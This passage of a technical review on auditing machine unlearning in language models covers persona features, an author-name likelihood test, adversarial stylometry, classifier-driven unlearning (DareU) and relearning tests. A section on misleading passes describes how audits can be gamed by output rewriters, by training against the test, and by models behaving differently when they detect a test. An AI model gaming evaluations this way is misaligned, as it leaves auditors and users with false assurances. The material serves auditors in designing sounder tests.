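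$$h=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}h+b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is usually a function that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), which looks for features linked to writing habits, enforces sparsity with a fixed limit instead. Its autoencoders have 82,944 features, of which at most 64 are active for any token. A single feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as San Francisco.

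Gwern's method doesn't require knowing what the features mean, because nobody has a labelled list of everything a model might infer about an author. He compares it to twin studies, which estimate the influence of genes without identifying any particular gene. The experimenter runs many texts by one author on different topics through the model and keeps the features that are active in all of them. Gwern calls this set the author's persona. To check how stable the features are, the experimenter compares texts that the same person wrote on different days in answer to the same prompt.

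The experimenter then forces author X's persona to stay active while the model predicts text by author Y. If the model predicts Y's text worse than usual, the increase in error measures how much its inferences about the author normally help. Gwern suggests, purely as an illustration, that they might reduce error by about 0.01 bits per character on social media posts. Giving the model explicit facts about Y, such as age or location, should remove part of the added error, and the size of that part shows how much of the model's knowledge about the author those facts account for.

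The proposal has several difficulties as an audit of unlearning. The persona, like an authorship probe, may only detect surface traits of the text, such as long sentences or semicolons, so the auditor would need to compare the result with the retrained reference model's. An autoencoder trained on the original model may also reconstruct the unlearned model's activations badly, especially after RMU, and one trained separately may divide them into different features. Forcing features on can disrupt a model's predictions whatever the features represent, so the experimenter should also force on a random set of the same number of features at the same strength. No published experiment appears to have carried out the proposal.

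### The author-name likelihood test

An auditor can run a simpler version of the same experiment by changing a name in the prompt. The auditor gives the model a neutral summary of a passage by the erased novelist, along with a statement of who wrote it. The auditor then measures the probability the model assigns to the real passage, once with her name and once with each of several other authors' names. If the model has learned how she writes, her name should make the passage more probable. The one-shot style-transfer method also compares probabilities, but its prompt includes a sample of the author's writing. This prompt identifies her only by name, so knowledge of her style has to come from the weights.

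Write $c$ for the summary, $a$ for the novelist and $b_1,\dots,b_K$ for the rival authors. For model $m$ and a passage $t$ of $n$ tokens, the benefit of naming the novelist is

$$s_m(t)=\frac1n\left[\log p_m(t\mid c,a)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_m(t\mid c,b_k)\right].$$

Her name might also raise the probability of any prose from her period, so the auditor subtracts the average benefit for comparable passages by authors whom none of the prompts mention:

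$$R_m=\operatorname{mean}\,s_m(\text{her passages})-\operatorname{mean}\,s_m(\text{other authors' passages}).$$

The summary reduces the influence of $C_a$, because the model receives the passage's subject along with each name. As a further check, the auditor can recalculate the score from function words alone.

The passages must not have been in any model's training data, or the right name could help a model recall a page it has memorised. The auditor could use work that the novelist published after training ended, or chapters that the experimenter withheld. Scoring her prose directly would be a problem because NPO lowers the probability of text like hers. Comparing the probabilities under different names cancels that reduction if it is the same under every name.

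Scores per token will look small. Gwern's 0.01 bits per character is about 0.03 nats per token, at four or five characters per token (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). Over 500 tokens this adds up to 15 nats, which makes the passage about three million times more probable.

The next table uses invented numbers to show the original model, the retrained reference and four possible results for an unlearned model. The retained authors are writers the developer did not try to erase, each scored in the same way. The last column gives the share of the model's imitations that a verifier attributes to the novelist.

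| Model | $R$ for the novelist | $R$ for retained authors | Loss on ordinary prose | Imitations attributed to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.040 | 0.038 | 2.50 | 60% |
| Retrained reference | 0.010 | 0.038 | 2.50 | 8% |
| Unlearned: suppression | 0.036 | 0.037 | 2.52 | 7% |
| Unlearned: removal | 0.011 | 0.037 | 2.52 | 8% |
| Unlearned: general damage | 0.012 | 0.011 | 3.10 | 5% |
| Unlearned: reversal | −0.020 | 0.036 | 2.53 | 1% |

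The reference model scores above zero because it was trained on reviews that quote the novelist. The original model scores 0.030 higher than the reference model, and this difference is the positive control.

In the suppression row, the model no longer produces convincing imitations, but 0.026 of the 0.030 (87%) remains. Her name still helps the model predict sentences it has never seen, so it has kept most of what it learned about her prose. In the removal row, only 3% remains, and the model's knowledge of other authors is intact.

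If unlearning damages the model generally, the novelist's score falls almost as low as it would if her writing had been removed. But the retained authors' scores also fall by about 70%, and the model becomes much worse at predicting ordinary prose. The auditor then can't tell whether unlearning removed anything specific to the novelist.

A negative score means that the novelist's name makes the model worse at predicting her prose in particular. NPO could cause this by lowering the probability of her passages after prompts that name her. A model never trained on her books should not show this effect, so the negative score is a trace of what the original model learned and should not be read as especially thorough forgetting.

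Removal is the hardest result to establish. Suppose the auditor scores 100 of the author's passages, and the difference between the unlearned and reference models has a standard deviation of 0.03 across passages. The standard error is then 0.003, so the observed difference of 0.001 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.005 to 0.007. Even if the original model's excess of 0.030 is exact, up to 23% of it could have survived. With 400 passages and the same observed difference, the limit would be 13%.

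A low score may also mean only that unlearning has cut the link between her name and her style. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) shows how much the way a prompt is written can matter. After unlearning with questions in romanised Hindi, the likelihood of the correct answer to a question about an invented author's genre fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Hindi script, the likelihood fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise found that unlearning in English worked for questions in Spanish and Italian but not in Hindi script. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with other ways of referring to the novelist, such as the title of one of her books or her name in another script. Gwern's argument applies to this test too, since some untried prompt might bring out the knowledge.

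### The nearest published tests

No published study appears to have tested whether an unlearned model recognises an author's prose, by this method or any other.

The closest experiments use facts about authors. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) gives unlearned models a description of an invented author from TOFU without the name. Several models still reconstructed the author's identity, and one leaked the surname, but they were recognising a biography rather than a piece of writing. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares the probabilities that an unlearned model and a model trained only on the retain set assign to the same answers. The likelihood test needs this comparison, but the answers here are again facts. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a text classifier on the material to be forgotten and applies it to the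 unlearned model's responses, so it tests what the model writes rather than what it recognises.

The fantasy novel used by Jia and colleagues would suit a first attempt. An experimenter could use the same withheld chapters and reference model as a production test of that novel, and score the chapters under the novelist's name and the names of other fantasy writers. The training text would have to include each author's name, or the model could not learn who wrote which prose.

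## Training or rewriting text to defeat authorship attribution

The tests described so far assume that nobody is trying to beat them. Adversarial stylometry studies how people can change a text so that a stylometrist attributes it to the wrong person or to nobody. Most of this research concerns people who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers. It also matters for audits of unlearning, because a developer has a reason to make an erased author's style undetectable whether or not the model has forgotten it.

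### Writers who disguised their style

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each supplied at least 6,500 words of their own formal writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their usual style, with no advice on how to do so. For the second, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and narrated their own day in his style. They weren't professional writers or stylometrists, and the whole task took about an hour on average.

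The researchers tested three attribution methods on random sets of 5 to 40 candidates. One used nine simple measures, such as sentence length and readability. Another used the writer's choice of synonyms, and the third used 557 features, mostly function words. When participants disguised their writing, accuracy fell from over 95% in the best case to about chance, and only the method with 557 features stayed above chance. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The method with 557 features generally did so about half as often as the others. Participants had mostly changed features such as sentence length and word length, which the nine simple measures depend on.

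The original experiment had no control group. It compared new passages on set topics with old essays on subjects the writers had chosen, so a change of topic could look like successful disguise. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated it with new writers, who all described their neighbourhoods. They randomly assigned 21 people to write normally, 27 to disguise their style and 17 to imitate McCarthy. With ten candidates, where guessing would give 10%, accuracy was about 40% for the normal essays and about 20% for either kind of deception. Much of the fall in accuracy in the original experiment therefore probably came from the change of topic.

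Even the halving could be due to chance. Each person wrote one essay, so the figures amount to roughly eight correct attributions among 21 normal essays and five among 27 disguised ones. An audit without the original model as a control would have the same flaw as the 2012 experiment.

The two studies also tested disguising passages automatically by translating them into another language and back. In the 2012 study, this typically lowered attribution accuracy only from about 65% to 50%, or from 85% to 75% for the synonym method, and it often garbled the meaning. In the replication, which used newer translation software, back-translation worked about as well as imitating McCarthy.

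### Language models that disguise, imitate and verify

Language models can now hide an author's style, imitate it, and judge who wrote a text. Hiding seems to be the easiest. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which open models defeated verifiers in up to 92% of attempts to hide an author and up to 78% of attempts to impersonate one. These are the best results of deliberate attacks. Ordinary prompting is much weaker, as GPT-4o's failed impersonations in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* showed.

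*Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) studied how disguising authors, imitating them and verifying authorship affect each other. Four models rewrote speeches by US presidents, posts from the website Quora and essays by ordinary people, either to disguise the author or to imitate them. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had been the best verifier at 89% accuracy, then judged authorship using the rewritten texts. The table gives its percentage accuracy when the rewriting models also received details such as the author's name. Low figures mean good disguise and high figures mean good imitation.

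| Rewriting model | Disguise: speeches / Quora / essays | Imitation: speeches / Quora / essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 / 67 / 59 | 73 / 78 / 68 |
| o3-mini | 58 / 59 / 51 | 70 / 73 / 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 66 / 69 / 61 | 87 / 89 / 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 / 57 / 51 | 65 / 82 / 67 |

The verifier performed close to chance on the best disguises. A simpler measure, the similarity of word frequencies to those in the author's own texts, would have missed the difference between imitation and disguise, because imitations scored 0.11 to 0.13 and disguises 0.10 to 0.12.

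Nguyen and colleagues also put texts through five rounds of imitation followed by disguise. Each imitation restored some of the author's style, which the next disguise removed, but later imitations restored less. Withholding the author's details lowered verification accuracy throughout, so the imitating model probably relied partly on what it already knew about the author.

A low attribution score is therefore easy to obtain, because a text can differ from a novelist's prose in many ways and a classifier may need only a small difference. Brennan and colleagues cite an analysis of the Federalist Papers, the anonymous essays of 1787–88, in which 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton. The analysis changed only the word counts, not the essays, so it shows that the classifier was fragile but doesn't show how the edited prose would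 have read.

### DareU, an unlearning method that trains against a classifier

People who disguise their writing usually don't know which classifier they face. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, assumes that they have no control over the investigator's data, model or training. A developer who builds the classifier knows it and controls all three. DareU, the method Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, uses a classifier to drive unlearning.

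They assume that several data owners contributed texts to a model's fine-tuning and that some of them, the set $\mathcal{O}$, now want their data removed. Let $D_i$ be owner $i$'s data, $y_d$ the model's own answer to a question $d$ from that data, and $A_i(y_d)$ a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the answer derives from owner $i$. DareU looks for the model weights $\theta$ that minimise

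$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{O}}\mathbb{E}_{d\sim D_i}\big[A_i(y_d)\big].$$

It does so in four steps:

1. The developer trains a small language model to classify texts by owner, then freezes it.
2. The model that is to forget answers questions from the forget set. The classifier scores each answer at about 15 points as it grows longer.
3. The system converts each score $b$ into a reward of $\ln(1-b)/1.05$, with a floor of −1. A score of 0.10 earns −0.10, a score of 0.30 earns −0.34, and anything above about 0.65 earns −1. It averages the rewards so far and subtracts a penalty for large departures from the model's previous version.
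4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, makes tokens more probable if they earned more than expected. A separate term keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

The argument for the attribution objective is that gradient ascent and NPO reward improbable text, including nonsense. In one example, the original model's correct answer had an attribution score of 0.9998, a retrained model's wrong guess scored 0.006, and the word "keen" repeated many times scored 0.28. The attribution objective correctly favors the wrong guess, while an objective that only lowers probability favors the repeated word.

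The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 10% of TOFU. ROUGE here compares each answer with the correct one. The combined score measures how close a model's ROUGE scores are to the retrained reference model's, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | ROUGE, forget set | ROUGE, retain set | Combined score | Attribution score | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.455 | 0.738 | 0% |
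| Retrained reference | 0.381 | 0.917 | 1.000 | not reported | 0% |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.816 | 0.324 | 4% |
| Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.601 | 0.614 | 0.549 | 0% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0.548 | 0.394 | 0% |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.239 | 0.164 | 24% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 100% |

DareU came closest to the reference on the forget set and had the best combined score, as it did with a second model, Qwen3-8B. This version of NPO lacked a retain term and might have done better with one.

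These results concern facts, not style. GPT-4 wrote every answer in TOFU, so the classifier has to tell owners apart mainly by names and subject matter. DareU is evidence of what happens when attribution becomes a training target, but nobody appears to have tried this with a novelist's prose.

### Whether a low score still measures forgetting

Lu and colleagues argue that DareU did more than teach the model to avoid answering the exact questions used in training. When they reworded the forget-set questions, DareU's ROUGE score was 0.321, close to the retrained model's 0.348 and well below the original model's 0.522.

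The method also worked with poor classifiers. Adding noise that reduced the classifier's accuracy from 88% to 49% lowered the combined score only from 0.816 to 0.771. But random noise largely averages out over many answers, while a model in training can exploit a systematic blind spot in every answer.

Gradient ascent had by far the lowest attribution score, 0.013, but every answer it produced was gibberish, an outcome the objective was supposed to avoid rewarding. Lu and colleagues point to a correlation between attribution scores and forget-set ROUGE across the original model and eight unlearning methods. The correlation is about 0.72, but it drops to about 0.11 when gradient ascent, the original model and a model with only extra training on the retain set are all excluded. In another check, they deleted words from forget-set answers and found that attribution and ROUGE fell together. Deleting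 words from a finished answer doesn't change the model, so this experiment also shows that the score can fall without any forgetting.

An independent classifier gives a better test. Let $T$ be the resemblance to the owner's data that a perfect judge would find, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the errors of two classifiers:

$$S_1=T+E_1,\qquad S_2=T+E_2 .$$

Training against the first classifier lowers $S_1$ by reducing $T$ or by making $E_1$ more negative. A fall in $S_2$ measures the fall in $T$ only if the second classifier doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Lu and colleagues ran such a comparison with another classifier and with a watermark of invisible characters that they inserted into each owner's texts before training.

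| Measure | Original model | After DareU | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used in training | 0.738 | 0.324 | 56% |
| Second classifier | 0.820 | 0.423 | 48% |
| Watermark | 0.854 | 0.703 | 18% |

Most of the improvement carried over to the second classifier, so the answers did change. However, both classifiers learned from the same labelled texts and could rely on the same names. The watermark doesn't depend on wording, and most of its signal survived. A retrained model should score near zero on the forgotten owner's watermark because it would never have seen it. This score may be hard to lower, though, since training directly against the watermark reduced it only to 0.772.

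A test of the model's probabilities supports the same conclusion. In a second experiment, the forget set was 400 abstracts of scientific papers from one subject category. A version of Min-K% Prob ranked an abstract from this set above an unseen one 91% of the time for the original Llama model, 88% after DareU and 58% for the retrained model. The unlearned model's probabilities still revealed nearly as much about its training data as before. The test is uninformative on TOFU, because even the retrained model scored above 99%.

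The relearning results suggest that DareU left some residual capability. Lu and colleagues trained the unlearned models on the forget set again and plotted how much each one's ROUGE score rose. DareU's score rose more slowly than those of gradient ascent, NPO and the model trained to say "I don't know", but those models started lower, two of them near zero, and so had more room to improve. The retrained model is a fairer comparison because it started at 0.381, close to DareU's 0.407. It relearned more slowly than DareU.

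A target of zero can also remove too much. When the researchers added paraphrases of the forget set to the retain set, the retrained model's forget-set ROUGE rose to 0.559, because it could legitimately learn the same facts from the paraphrases. DareU reached only 0.453, and its combined score of 0.797 was worse than the 0.916 from ordinary further training on the retain set. Zero would also be too low a target for a much-imitated novelist, but Lu and colleagues don't report an average attribution score for the retrained model that could be used instead.

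When a model has been trained against a classifier, a low score on that classifier mainly shows that the training worked. Lu and colleagues themselves warn that de-attribution may not certify unlearning, and they advise users to verify unlearning by other methods.

### Misleading passes and how to detect them

A filter or rewriter placed after the model can make it pass the attribution test without changing its weights. The disguises in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments involved no unlearning. If the rewriter treats all text alike, it will also hide authors whom the developer never tried to erase, so the auditor should check whether those authors' attribution scores have also fallen. The size of the drop is hard to predict, because *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) found that some language models' texts are more resistant to automatic rewriting than others. A rewriter that acts only on the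 erased author's style would leave the other authors' scores unchanged, so the auditor would need the model's raw output to detect it.

Training against the test is another cause. It need not be dishonest, and DareU does it openly. A developer does a milder version of this by trying ten unlearning settings and keeping the one that puts the model's prose farthest from the novelist's by Burrows's Delta. The chosen model will probably show a weaker result on a measure that wasn't used to choose it. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so its results may not reflect its ordinary behaviour.

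Developers have a harder time training against classifiers that the auditor keeps secret. Secrecy helps little if the hidden classifier resembles one the developer already has, because DareU's gains carried over almost fully between two similar classifiers. Repeated audits also weaken this protection, since a developer who sees a score after every attempt can gradually adjust the model to the hidden classifier. The auditor can slow this down by reporting only a pass or a fail and replacing the classifier from time to time.

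Using several feature sets also helps because changing some features can leave others intact. In the 2012 experiment, amateurs altered the few features that came to mind and left enough of the other 557 intact for the largest feature set to perform best. An auditor could combine function words, letter sequences, a learned style embedding and a language model's probabilities. However, more measures also produce more false alarms. If five independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will flag a clean model 23% of the time, so the auditor should decide beforehand how many tests must agree.

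Direct access to the model is the most useful safeguard. It lets the auditor collect outputs before any filter or rewriter changes them, compare the probabilities the model assigns under different authors' names, train new probes on the activations, and run relearning tests. None of these depends on the classifier that the developer may have trained against. Without this access, the auditor can still test the service that users see, but should report the result as a finding about that service, not about what the model has forgotten.

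## Relearning tests: retraining a model briefly to see what returns

In a relearning test, the auditor trains the unlearned model for a short time and measures how much of the erased capability comes back. If the model regains knowledge that the training text didn't contain and that nobody could infer from it, the model must have kept that knowledge. If the text did contain it, the model may have learned it again. Psychologists have used a similar idea since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much faster he could relearn a list he had apparently forgotten.

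The test can also work without training. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the tester puts related material, such as a summary of the book, into the prompt.

### The Harry Potter experiments

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels by training it to predict words as if it had never read them. They estimated those predictions in two steps. First, GPT-4 listed distinctive expressions from the books and suggested generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". This gave a dictionary of about 1,500 terms, and the original model then read the altered text. Second, they trained a copy of the model further on the novels, which made Potter-related words even more likely. They subtracted this increase from the original model's scores:

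$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_0-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_+-v_0).$$

Here $v_0$ holds the original model's score for each possible next word in the altered text, $v_+$ holds the copy's scores for the real text, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With $\alpha=5$, the method strongly penalises any word that the extra training made more likely. Eldan and Russinovich then trained the original model to predict the highest-scoring generic word when given the real text.

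The unlearning took about one GPU-hour. A familiarity score based on 300 prompts fell from 0.290 to 0.007, with only small losses on general benchmarks. The score counted names and details from the books, gave less weight to typical themes such as wizards, and didn't measure style.

One prompt asked for a short story in the style of Harry Potter. The original model began with the title "The Adventures of a Young Wizard", and the unlearned model with "It was a dark and stormy night". The second opening doesn't mention a wizard, but both are far too short to compare with J. K. Rowling's prose. The altered text also kept most of her sentence structure, so the predictions that replaced her words may still have followed her phrasing.

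Eldan and Russinovich found only a few leaks, such as Hogwarts appearing in a list of fictional schools. They warned that their prompts might miss other ways of extracting the knowledge, and published the model so that others could try. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reported that the model readily gave facts about the characters when asked in Russian.

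In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make it unlearn this material. For relearning, they trained the model on a sample of the same material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger". Where unlearning had been light, relearning recovered the name more than 70% of the time.

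The training sentences never named Hermione, so the model had only suppressed the name. But Llama-2 must also have been trained on internet text about her before the experiment, and a reference model retrained without the novels could produce her name too. The result is therefore good evidence of suppression but weaker evidence of residual capability.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues made a model memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then unlearn it. They gave the model the first half of each of 15 passages and compared its continuation with the real one. Training the unlearned model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, with no text from the excerpt, made its continuations much closer to the original wording, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. Verbatim memory had therefore survived unlearning, but the experiment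 didn't test whether the model could write new scenes in Rowling's style.

### Relearning from harmless text

Hu and colleagues call this benign relearning, because the training text is harmless and doesn't answer the test questions. They also tried it on the hazardous subjects in WMDP, where an AI judge scored answers from 1 to 10. One model scored 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after training on general public information. In tests where unlearning changed only a small adapter, the original model scored 5.92, and relearning raised the scores as follows.

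| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 5.08 |

Some of these increases may not reflect recovered knowledge. The judge rated the quality and relevance of the answers, and gradient ascent can leave a model producing nonsense, so training on almost any fluent text might raise the score by repairing the writing. A test that requires a specific missing answer, such as Hermione's name, avoids this problem.

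To study why training on harmless text can bring back erased knowledge, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They made it forget the lists, then trained it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". After the longest relearning run, "Mark" came back in every test if the original lists had contained the pair seven times, in 23% of tests if they had contained it three times, and in none if they had contained it once. Relearning depended on how strongly the two names were linked. An author's habits occur together on every page, so relearning one might revive others, but the experiment tested only names.

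The form of the training text may matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten invented authors from TOFU, then tried to recover their full names. One training set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. Training on the second set recovered more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods tested, even though it never mentioned the forgotten authors.

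In an earlier benchmark, models recovered more when they were retrained on text closer to the forgotten subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues showed that this could be an artefact of the training budget. The benchmark made one pass through each set of text, so larger sets received more training steps. It also measured recovery only at the end, although recovery rose and fell during training. When they gave every set the same number of steps and used the best result from any point in training, most of the difference disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry.

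### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that permits more training without giving away the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal is complete when

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0,$$

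where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, someone who examined the unlearned weights would learn nothing about whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can calculate how much supposedly forgotten information a large model still holds, so testers estimate it with independent facts. The developer makes the model forget a set of facts. The tester splits them at random into a training group $T$ and a test group $V$, retrains the model on $T$, and asks about $V$. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one, so correct answers about $V$ must come from what the model already held. Retraining on $T$ can make the facts in $V$ accessible by removing a general tendency to withhold such answers.

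Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. They applied RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Their recovery rate is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on }V\text{ after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on }V\text{ after the same retraining}} .$$

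According to the abstract, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy before unlearning. The results section gives 88% as a lower bound, which was exceeded for every method and every set of facts that the model had learned in its original training. The formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one scored 53% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%. But guessing among four choices gives 25%, so the model would have recovered 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 42%. Deeb and Roger's conclusion that most of the knowledge was hidden rather than removed still holds after this correction.

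The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%. A control model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, complete removal would give a recovery rate just above 31%. The two methods with rates below 35% may therefore have removed almost all of the birthdays.

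Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Similarly, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that process both pictures and text forget knowledge from their original training more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. The experiments with Dutch authors and with Book X both used models that were first fine-tuned on the books, so removal could look easier there than it would be for a novelist whose work was in the original training data.

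The researchers also ran a positive control. They taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information was certainly still in the weights. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test can therefore detect knowledge hidden in this way.

### Forgetting that relearning can or cannot reverse

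Relearning doesn't always succeed. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether it also destroys what the model should keep. The ideal is irreversible forgetting without wider damage. The table gives their accuracy figures for Yi-6B after 100 successive unlearning requests, carried out by gradient ascent on a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code.

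| Learning rate | Forget set: original / unlearned / relearned | Retain set: original / unlearned / relearned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9 / 16.8 / 80.8 | 65.5 / 14.4 / 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9 / 9.1 / 80.0 | 65.5 / 6.2 / 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 / 0.0 / 2.1 | 65.5 / 0.0 / 1.8 |

All three models looked ruined after unlearning, but relearning fully restored the first two. The third stayed ruined, so its forgetting was irreversible but useless.

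The relearning text for this table was the forget set itself, so some of the recovery could be new learning. The relearned scores of 80.8 and 80.0 exceed the original 78.9, as one would expect if the model had learned the test material again. Xu and colleagues report that in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, which is harder to explain as new learning.

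Xu and colleagues found one apparent case of the ideal, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after training on unrelated data. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%, and training on unrelated data is a weaker relearning test than training on the forget set. They reasonably call the forgetting "seemingly" irreversible.

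Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why relearning is often so easy. They split a model's activations into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning reverses in component $k$ after $T_r$ steps is

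$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that relearning has reversed 90% of the change in one component. In a component with a tenth of the variance, it would have reversed only 21%, and in one with a hundredth, about 2%.

They therefore removed the dominant components from the unlearning loss, so that unlearning would concentrate on the minor ones. They tested this on cybersecurity questions from WMDP with Deeb and Roger's split. The original model scored 57.6%.

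| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With an earlier robust technique | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Targeting minor components helped little by itself, but combining it with the earlier technique kept the relearned score fairly close to chance, with almost no loss of general ability. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) also reports that knowledge unlearned with a method called JensUn++ didn't resurface when the model trained further on the retain set.

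Resistance to relearning doesn't establish that a capability has been removed. Xiao and colleagues say a method can resist relearning because its changes are slow to reverse. A good result is less informative if the developer designed the unlearning around the relearning test, just as it is if the developer trained against the auditor's classifier.

### Collapsed models that look resistant

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has broken it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, combined a relearning test with a measure of how much unlearning had changed the model internally. For a collection of texts $C$, they calculate how sensitive the loss $L$ is to each weight $\theta_i$, and then the relative change in these sensitivities between the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

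$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,\qquad \Delta(C)=\frac{\|F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|}.$$

The researchers computed $\Delta$ separately for the forget set, for related text that the model should keep, and for general text. They then trained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each regained.

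| Unlearned models | Change on forget text | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged: ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.03–0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but working: RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed: gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

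The collapsed models may have regained little because they could no longer use what they learned. Their accuracy on general subjects had also fallen sharply, and they predicted ordinary text far worse, with perplexity hundreds or thousands of times higher. The last column alone is therefore not enough to conclude that their unlearning was the most durable.

The almost unchanged models also regained nothing, because they had forgotten nothing, so they serve as a control. Retraining on the same 50 documents raised their scores by at most 0.6 points, so the documents taught little that would help with the test questions. Most of the 27 points RMU regained and the 30 points Adaptive-RMU regained therefore probably came from knowledge the models had before unlearning.

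Across the 11 models, the change on forget text had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained (p = 0.030). This is modest evidence that the internal measure can predict recovery. Much of the correlation could come from the gap between models that had lost no accuracy and models that had lost a lot. DPO had the largest change among the working models, but it had lost only 9% of its original accuracy, so it had little to regain. Dividing the accuracy regained by the accuracy lost would give a fairer comparison.

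Xu and colleagues found the opposite: larger internal changes predicted worse recovery. The two findings are compatible if recovery first rises and then falls as changes get larger. A tiny change leaves nothing to recover, a moderate one suppresses knowledge that relearning can restore, and a very large one destroys the model. An auditor can't tell which has happened from the size of the change alone.

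### Why an author's style cannot be split like a list of facts

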